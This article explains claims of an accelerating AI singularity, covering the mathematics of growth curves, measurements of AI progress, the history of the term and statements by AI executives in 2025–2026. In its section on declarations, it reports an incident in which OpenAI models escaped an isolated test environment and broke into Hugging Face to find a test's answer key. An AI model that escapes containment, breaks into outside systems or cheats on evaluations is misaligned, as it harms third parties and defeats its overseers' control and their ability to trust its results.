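# Claims of an accelerating singularity in AI progress: meaning, arguments and evidence

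## What separates fast progress, accelerating progress and a singularity?

In technology, a singularity is a supposed point at which change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier expectations fail. The word comes from mathematics, where it is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. Futurists have used it loosely since the 1950s. Since 2025, the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have said that a singularity in AI is near or has already begun.

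Few people who follow the field doubt that AI is improving quickly. They disagree about whether progress is speeding up and, if so, whether it will settle at a faster, steady pace or become a runaway process. In early 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, while Silicon Valley was debating whether progress was exponential or superexponential. Both terms have exact meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on those meanings.

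A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its growth among the main drivers of recent gains.

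Two organisations supply many of the public measurements. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests frontier models and, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), assesses the risk that people lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks trends in the field. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), combines many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model.

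### Four ways to grow

Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. Here is what happens next under four laws of growth.

| Years | Linear | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

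Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time never changes. Exponential growth can be slow, even though "exponential" has come to mean "extremely fast" in everyday speech. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. At 3% a year, a typical figure for an economy, doubling takes about 23 years.

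In the double-exponential column, the doubling time shrinks. The first four doublings take 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 years. The values soon become absurdly large but are finite at every future date, whereas the hyperbolic column has no values from year 2 onwards.

Economists usually describe these cases with one equation, dy/dt = k·yʳ, where dy/dt is the rate at which y changes, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly the size of y affects its own growth. When r = 0, size has no effect and growth is linear. When r = 1, y grows in proportion to its size, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doubling y more than doubles dy/dt, and growth is hyperbolic.

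Double-exponential growth is missing from that list, and Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this omission has misled people. The power law cannot produce such growth, which comes from a slightly different equation, dy/dt = y·log y. Anyone who works only with the power law will wrongly conclude that all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

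### How a formula reaches infinity by a fixed date

Take the power law with r = 2, so that dy/dt = k·y². The trick is to look at 1/y instead of y. Dividing both sides by y² shows that 1/y falls at the constant rate k. If y starts at y0, then

1/y = 1/y0 − k·t, and therefore y = y0/(1 − k·y0·t).

Because 1/y falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at a definite time, t = 1/(k·y0), when y has no finite value. With y0 = 1 and k = 0.5, the formula becomes y = 1/(1 − 0.5t), and 1/y reaches zero at t = 2.

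| Doubling | Time it takes (years) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 512 to 1,024 | about 0.002 | about 1.998 |

If the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

A singularity requires the total time for all future doublings to be finite, and shrinking doubling times don't guarantee that. In the double-exponential column, doubling times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to have a limit. A thousand doublings take about ten years, and a million take about twenty. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on. It would eventually outgrow every exponential but never reach a singularity.

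The test concerns the whole future course of the curve, so a finite stretch of data cannot settle it without strong assumptions about the curve's form. In the worked example, with y0 = 1 and k = 0.5, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 moves the singularity from year 2 to year 20. At 1.01 it moves to year 200, and at exactly 1 it disappears. Yet the first doubling takes between 16 and 17 months whether the exponent is 1.1, 1.01 or 1. Measurements of AI capability are much too rough to tell such exponents apart, and Ord warns that near the borderline it will be extremely hard to determine the future behaviour from the data.

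### What the date can and cannot tell us

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) notes that basic physics rules out both infinite output in finite time and exponential growth that lasts forever. It takes seriously a path that resembles one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares this with theories of gravity, where infinities in the equations show where the theory stops applying. The date at which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity is likewise best read as the date by which factors outside the formula must have changed the path of growth.

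World population is an example of growth that accelerated and then slowed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) starts from an estimate of 300 million people two thousand years ago. That population took more than 1,600 years to double. Going from 1 to 2 billion took 123 years, up to 1927, and going from 2 to 4 billion took 47. A curve with a singularity fits this record far better than an exponential does. But the annual growth rate peaked at 2.1% around 1970, some eighty years before the singularity date of 2052 (give or take ten years) that Johansen and Sornette derived from their fits. Estimates of the date also varied. One of their simpler fits gave 2078, and an analysis forty years earlier gave 2026.

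The hyperbola fit many centuries of population growth and correctly implied that the pattern could not last, but it poorly predicted when the pattern would end. Population growth also counts against Felten's remark that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised this objection in a comment under Felten's post, noting that the population growth rate had climbed from about 0.001% a year to 1%.

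Ord argues that a hyperbolic model may apply over a limited range, and be useful there, even though it ends in an impossibility. Suppose the quantity in the worked example has a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level, and nothing slows it noticeably until it gets close. It reaches the ceiling at about t = 1.998. The formula would then have been right for nearly two years and across a thousandfold rise, which is most of what a person living through it would care about. "Nothing grows to infinity" is therefore a weak objection to a prediction of runaway progress. A better objection would give some reason to think that the ceiling is low or that something will slow the process early.

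### The curve that looks exponential at first

Growth that meets a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Its equation is dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. This is the equation for exponential growth multiplied by (1 − y/K), which falls towards zero as y approaches K. While y is small, this factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The table below compares a quantity that doubles every year with a logistic curve that starts at the same rate and has a ceiling of 1,000.

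| Years | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

After six years and a sixtyfold rise, the exponential and logistic curves differ by only 6%. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, just before year 10, at half its ceiling.

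Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons, whose growth METR had described as exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the leading models released up to November 2025 and found an inflection point in June 2025. They did not offer this as a firm forecast, and they said that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. The June 2025 date has not held up, because an S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, went far beyond that level. Todd gives its time horizon as 14 hours at a 50% success rate.

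The more general argument by Ge and colleagues still holds. They treated a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. They proved that when several S-curves with staggered inflection points are multiplied together, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last of them flattens. On this view, a long exponential trend in AI may be a series of separate breakthroughs that lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving.

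### Fast, accelerating, runaway

People often run together three claims about AI that need different evidence.

Progress is fast when its rate is high. In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, so it more than tripled each year. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which multiplies it by only 1.4 each year. A constant seven-month doubling time is fast but not accelerating, and it can still produce startling forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the trend to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Ord similarly argues that if AI tools made research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the dangers associated with an intelligence explosion, even though the curve had kept its basic shape.

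Progress is accelerating if the rate itself has gone up. There is an ambiguity here that causes endless confusion. An exponential adds a larger amount every year, so in absolute terms it always accelerates, while its percentage rate stays the same. In the debate about AI, acceleration normally means a rise in the percentage rate, or in the slope of a line on a logarithmic chart. (Whether scores for AI capability can bear this kind of comparison is a difficulty of its own.)

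There is evidence of acceleration by that standard. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, half the earlier figure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

Progress can speed up once and then continue at a steady, faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. Three of the measures showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted those three best, with the steeper line for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. This fit implies a single increase in speed, but several curves that show continuing acceleration fitted nearly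 as well.

A total can grow at a rising rate even when each of its parts grows at a steady one. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so the total's growth looked faster than exponential because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If both companies kept to their own rates, the total's growth would level off at about ten times a year.

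Runaway progress also requires each gain in speed to help cause the next, so that doubling times keep shrinking without any new outside push until some limit intervenes. The usual candidate for this feedback loop is AI that does the research needed to build better AI. In METR's *Notes* for July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham treat as a separate question whether the feedback from AI-assisted research could be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Trammell and Korinek similarly distinguish three cases for the economy, which are a permanent rise in the growth rate, such as the Industrial Revolution brought, a growth rate that climbs without bound, and output that becomes infinite in finite time. In its first few years, a one-off rise could look much like the start of either of the other two, so the case for runaway progress needs evidence about the feedback loop as well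 as the shape of the curve.

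## Where does the term come from, and what do people mean by it now?

The feedback loop was added to the idea later. Most histories of the word begin with a 1958 obituary that doesn't mention self-improving machines, and the statistician who described such machines in the 1960s used a different name for what they would do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word with self-improving machines in the 1980s and 1990s. People now use "singularity" for at least four claims, which contradict one another in their strong forms.

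### Von Neumann and the "essential singularity"

John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing, died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), also a mathematician, recalled in the memoir *John von Neumann* a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, so we can't tell which of them chose the term.

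"Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in the mathematics of complex numbers, and it differs from the kind of singularity in the formula worked through earlier. That formula, y = 1/(1 − 0.5t), has what mathematicians call a pole at t = 2. As t gets close to 2 from either side, the size of y grows without limit. An essential singularity is wilder. The standard example is e^(1/x) at x = 0:

- At x = 0.1 the value is about 22,000, and at x = 0.01 it is a number with 44 digits.
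- At x = −0.1 the value is about 0.00005, and at x = −0.01 it is almost exactly zero.
- Along the imaginary numbers, the value circles zero at a distance of 1, faster and faster, and never settles.

Émile Picard proved that in any region around such a point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. You can therefore infer almost nothing about the function's value from being close to the point.

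Taken literally, the phrase suggests that prediction breaks down, not that anything goes to infinity. Ulam didn't explain it, and he may have meant "essential" in the everyday sense. But in the same memoir he compares von Neumann's habit of forecasting politics from ancient history to "analytic continuation", a technique that extends a function beyond the region where it is known but can't extend it to an essential singularity.

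In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann raised a more down-to-earth worry, that the planet was becoming too small for its technology. Better energy, control and communications had been speeding up large operations since the eighteenth century. But human reaction times and habits set most time scales, so people had mostly used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time. By 1955, states, markets and armies had grown to nearly fill the Earth, so people could no longer use extra speed to expand into new territory. He expected the resulting crisis to worsen up to 1980, as nuclear power, automation and deliberate control of the climate developed. He also thought the social consequences were "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them were wrong.

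Von Neumann's essay describes automation as industrial control and planning by devices with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes. It doesn't discuss machines more intelligent than people. He argues that technological change is accelerating and that there is a limit to what we can predict, and he attributes the trouble to the limited size of the Earth.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a self-improving machine comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a human baby's intelligence to cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's to cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it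 was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, with progress far faster than science had seen before. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument that later writers quote:

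1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

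Step 3 is a little too quick, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that people designed the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers pointed out that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. The argument also leaves open how big each improvement would be and how long it would take, which determines whether Good's loop would run away.

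Writers who quote Good often leave out the proviso in step 5. Chalmers and Sandberg both end their quotations just before it. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the whole paragraph, in which Good adds that this point about control seldom came up outside science fiction.

Good called this an intelligence explosion, not a singularity, though journalists now sometimes credit him with both terms. He did touch on the limits of prediction, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

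### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He first used it in print in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He argued that science-fiction writers could therefore no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they had to include a nuclear war that held technology back.

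The metaphor comes from physics. In an account of Vinge's work, the Long Now Foundation explains that the event horizon of a black hole is the region where light disappears from our universe, and the singularity is the point at the centre, where known laws and the ability to predict break down.

Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its best-known form. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

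- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large computer networks that do the same together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The first three depend on computer hardware, which had been improving very steadily. On that basis Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because, once it arrives, "our old models must be discarded". He could offer only analogies for what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, such as the rise of humankind among the animals.

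Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge considered the creation of a mind greater than ours essential, and wrote that without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also adopted Good's idea of a loop in which greater minds would create still greater ones on a shorter time scale. His essay covers acceleration, an intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction within a few paragraphs.

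He said the sign of failure would be performance curves beginning to level off in the early 2000s. This would happen if machine intelligence were impossible, or needed far more hardware than he assumed, because nobody could then automate the design work needed to improve performance further.

The idea's loose definition soon caused disagreement. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it on an email list for futurists, with Vinge taking part. Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a while, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any in the past. The economist Robin Hanson, exasperated, complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge's striking opinions about how soon and how fast were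 not part of the concept. Hanson had a point, since both claims could be true even if the change took a century.

### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed" (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). He expected exponential growth in the power of technology to bring this about, and supported the idea with historical charts. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted human-level AI by about 2029 and a merging of humans and computers by about 2045. He based the later date on the price of computing, calculating that $1,000 would by then buy a billion times the power of all the human brains alive when he wrote.

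The main forecasts were for different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | "Explosive" progress in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before the end of the twentieth century |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 |
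| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | About 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |

The dates predicted by Good and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky passed without the event, though Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing his estimate by the time Chalmers reported it. The period Vinge predicted has not ended. A missed date suggests that the forecaster misjudged the timing, but it is only weak evidence about whether the event is possible.

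### Four senses, and how they conflict

Sandberg's survey found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use by 2009. Some are close to opposites. One group of writers used the term for the inflection point of a logistic curve, after which progress slows. Most uses fall into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon for prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A fourth sense, in which progress becomes infinite at a finite date, had few if any defenders, but critics often attack it.

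| Sense | What has to be true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | The rate of technological progress keeps rising | Doubling times stay the same or get longer |
| Limit to prediction | Methods of forecasting that used to work stop working | People go on forecasting AI and its effects about as well as before |
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems design better successors, which do the same, in a self-reinforcing chain | Human researchers remain essential to each generation, or the gains dwindle |
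| Mathematical divergence | Speed or intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date | Any physical limit, however remote |

The top row sets a stricter standard than much of the literature. Sandberg's category of accelerating change includes plain exponential growth, in which the percentage rate never rises. By that looser standard, the steady improvement of computer chips already counted as a singularity in the 1970s, so announcing one in 2026 would convey nothing new.

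The divergence in the bottom row does follow from an argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once machines as intelligent as people do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the intervals keep halving as in the earlier worked example. Speed would become infinite after four years. The machines don't need to become more intelligent in any other way, which is why Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. He reserves "singularity" for Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

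Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level while human intelligence stays the same. People are poor at distinguishing degrees of intelligence far below their own, so the machines all seem equally stupid for a long time. When the machines then pass through the narrow human range and beyond it, observers would see this as a sudden leap.

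Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the believers into three schools and separated what each claims at its core from what it claims at its boldest. The core claims are that technological change feeds on itself, that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger, and that such minds could improve themselves. These support one another. The bold versions are another matter:

- Accelerating change: progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.
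- Event horizon: to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be that smart yourself, so the future after it appears is completely unpredictable.
- Intelligence explosion: each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by projecting Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the second claim, that nothing is predictable beyond that point. It also contradicts the third claim, because it assumes that far better designers wouldn't change the pace of chip design. The third claim contradicts the second too, because it is a confident prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

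Kurzweil's two dates run into this problem. If machines reach human level in 2029 and soon pass it, his curve must still hold for roughly another sixteen years to reach 2045. The curve is one of the old models that must be discarded in Vinge's view. In Good's view, the machines take over the design of computers, so the 2045 level arrives early. The 2045 date holds only if human-level machines speed up progress by exactly as much as Kurzweil's curve already assumes.

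The claim about prediction looks more plausible in a weaker form. In the 1998 debate, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing of human society, yet it treats people as large animals to avoid, and that crude model works rather well. We might likewise predict a few things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Someone who can't guess a chess computer's next move can still be fairly sure that it will win. People who describe the singularity as a horizon should therefore say which forecasts would fail, but most have not.

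### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. If we take the metaphor seriously, he was claiming that the process can't be reversed. Someone who falls past the event horizon of a black hole can't turn back but has not yet reached the singularity. The claim is false if governments, a war or a technical dead end could still stop the process, which was hard to rule out in 2025.

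Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay was more careful. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and warned that this "isn't the same thing" as AI rewriting its own code autonomously (quoted in Shivam, *AI singularity explained*, July 2026). This is an early form of the intelligence explosion, and his description is true if AI tools even slightly speed up the people who build the next AI. Altman also remarked that the world was so far "much less weird" than one would expect, which fits poorly with the idea of the singularity as the point where expectations fail.

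Several more declarations followed in 2026. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the current progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. By this account, the singularity is close but has not begun. He gave no date or mechanism, so almost nothing short of a long stagnation could refute the claim. He also estimated that AI might have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider. This suggests he was using the term in Kurzweil's sense, a period of very large and rapid change.

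Elon Musk has announced the singularity twice. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* mentions a declaration in January, and on 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. He was responding to news of recent AI advances, including a security incident that OpenAI had disclosed the day before. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answer key. Musk didn't define the term in his post, so his claim can't be checked. He may have meant only that AI is advancing very fast, which few would dispute. If he meant that AI systems now design their successors without people, the break-in is no evidence for it.

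Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment," he said, adding that he had been waiting for it all his life. Ten years earlier the idea had seemed so improbable that he and his colleagues joked about it over lunch. He did not say which sense he had in mind, and the remark fares differently under each:

- As a claim about accelerating change it may well be true, and measurements can test it.
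- As a claim about prediction it sits badly with his own habits. In 2025 he forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence in all areas by 2030, and people at a prediction horizon have no business giving dates.
- As a claim about an intelligence explosion it conflicts with his own timetable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the last of these objections when Business Insider asked researchers for their reactions. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell concluded that neither he nor Altman really believed the threshold had been met. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket were also doubtful, putting the chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people in every area, by the end of 2026 at 11%. Most accounts treat AGI as a step toward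 the singularity.

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He also compared reaching the singularity to falling into a black hole, where you may be unable to tell from the inside when you cross the edge. If he is right, nobody, including Altman, can confirm a claim to have just crossed it.

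Other critics expected AI to have desires or goals of its own, which the original texts do not require. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, thought a genuine singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals. But Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at designing machines, and it applies equally if people give the orders. Good answered the objection about motivation in 1962 by saying that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated.

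In Shivam's account of the replies, only James Barrat, a writer who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Vinge had also written of a runaway beyond any hope of control. But a system can escape control without improving itself, and it could also improve itself while remaining under control, as Good hoped.

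Lists of these declarations often include Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but probably shouldn't. His March 2026 statement was about AGI, which he said had in effect already been achieved. He has since dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation.

### The argument from a remarkable week

By November the case rested on research results rather than chief executives' statements. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) cited several from a six-day period. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A Stanford physicist published a proposal on quantum gravity after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a historian used the same model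 to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes.

Bauschard argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that people use some of it to build better AI, and that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". Bauschard says the argument rests on this pattern rather than on any single result. The historical claim is wrong, since neither Ulam's sentence nor Vinge's *Omni* column depends on a loop, but Good used the term's underlying idea in this sense, and it is a reasonable definition to choose.

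The week's results are strong evidence that AI can do original work of the highest order, which many people had denied, but they are weaker evidence that progress is accelerating. A week chosen because it had so many results can't show that they are becoming more frequent without a count of similar results from earlier periods. Bauschard does offer one observation about speed, calling it "the real headline". Claude improved a decades-old bound related to the Riemann hypothesis in August, and a full proof was released three months later. That is astonishingly quick, but we would need at least one more interval to compare it with before we could tell whether the pace is increasing.

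Most of the events also lie outside the loop. Identifying who drew a sketchbook in 1808, for example, won't help anyone build a better model. Bauschard's best candidate is from October, when OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, down from about 2.37. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of modern AI, so a faster method would make every model cheaper to train. But the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become indefinitely large. A method with a better exponent can still be slower at the sizes AI companies use, so we can't tell from the proof alone whether anyone's next model will train faster.

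## Does the long history of technology point to a singularity?

A few thousand years of history might show that progress is speeding up, which one remarkable week can't do. Several writers have taken a long record of inventions, population or economic output, found that it accelerates, and extended the curve into the future. One of these predictions can already be checked, because its date passed in November 2026.

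### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that biological and technological evolution both speed up because each stage provides the tools for the next. Primitive cells took billions of years to develop, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the first tools tens of thousands. By AD 1000 a "paradigm shift", meaning a fundamental change of method, took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

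His 2005 book charts this story. Each point is a milestone, such as the first cells or the printing press. The horizontal axis shows the milestone's age, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

But a list of milestones can produce this line whatever the true pace of change. Suppose someone picks milestones that are 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years old. The gaps between them are about 536, 249, 115, 54, 25 and 12 years. Each gap is about 54% of the age of the milestone that starts it, so the points form a straight line on a log-log chart. The line comes only from picking about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before.

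People tend to choose milestones this way because they remember recent inventions one by one but lump together older changes, such as farming, that took thousands of years. The chart's design also contributes to the pattern. The gap after a milestone can't be longer than the milestone's age, because the next milestone has to come before the present. And when the ages run from decades to billions of years, even large irregularities look small. Evenly spaced milestones would give a flat line, but people asked to list the great events of history would not space them evenly.

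This bias also makes the gaps shrink towards zero at whatever date the list is drawn up, so a scholar with the same bias in 1500 would have found history converging on 1500.

Kurzweil answered the charge of picking his own milestones by plotting fifteen lists, most of them from other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The milestones clustered around the same line. He therefore probably didn't rig the result, but the compilers all looked back from roughly the same date, so they probably shared a bias toward recent events.

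One of the lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with logistic curves. He argued that growth in nature eventually levels off, and that an S-curve could describe the milestones too. On his S-curve, the pace of change was peaking in the early 2000s, when he was writing, and the gaps between milestones would then lengthen.

Kurzweil had already accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Computing had passed through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. He thought the physical limits on computing were a couple of centuries away. His argument resembles the staggered S-curves of Ge and colleagues, and it too depends on each new technology arriving in time.

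Kurzweil's data on computers are better evidence than his milestones because they measure one quantity throughout, the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the growth really did accelerate. He fitted a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. He used "singularity" to mean the nearly vertical part of the curve, where change would look infinitely fast to people living through it, and he said plainly that it involved no mathematical break.

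For his curve to hold, the doubling time had to keep falling below one year. It seems to have lengthened instead. In 2022 Epoch AI found that the speed per dollar of graphics chips, the main hardware for AI, had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

### Doomsday on a Friday

World population offers a cleaner test than milestones do, because it doesn't require anyone to choose what to include. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published their test, *Doomsday* (1960), in the journal *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) describes the other two as his students.

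Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students suspected that people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might protect itself better against nature and so grow faster. They wrote this as

dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the population, and a and k are constants. The solution is

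N = K/(t0 − t)^k,

where K is another constant and t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. They called t0 "doomsday".

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the constants to all but the 1958 figure. They found k = 0.990, which makes the equation almost exactly the earlier dy/dt = k·y² case. K came to 179 billion and t0 to 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by 7%, which is a close fit for two thousand years of patchy records.

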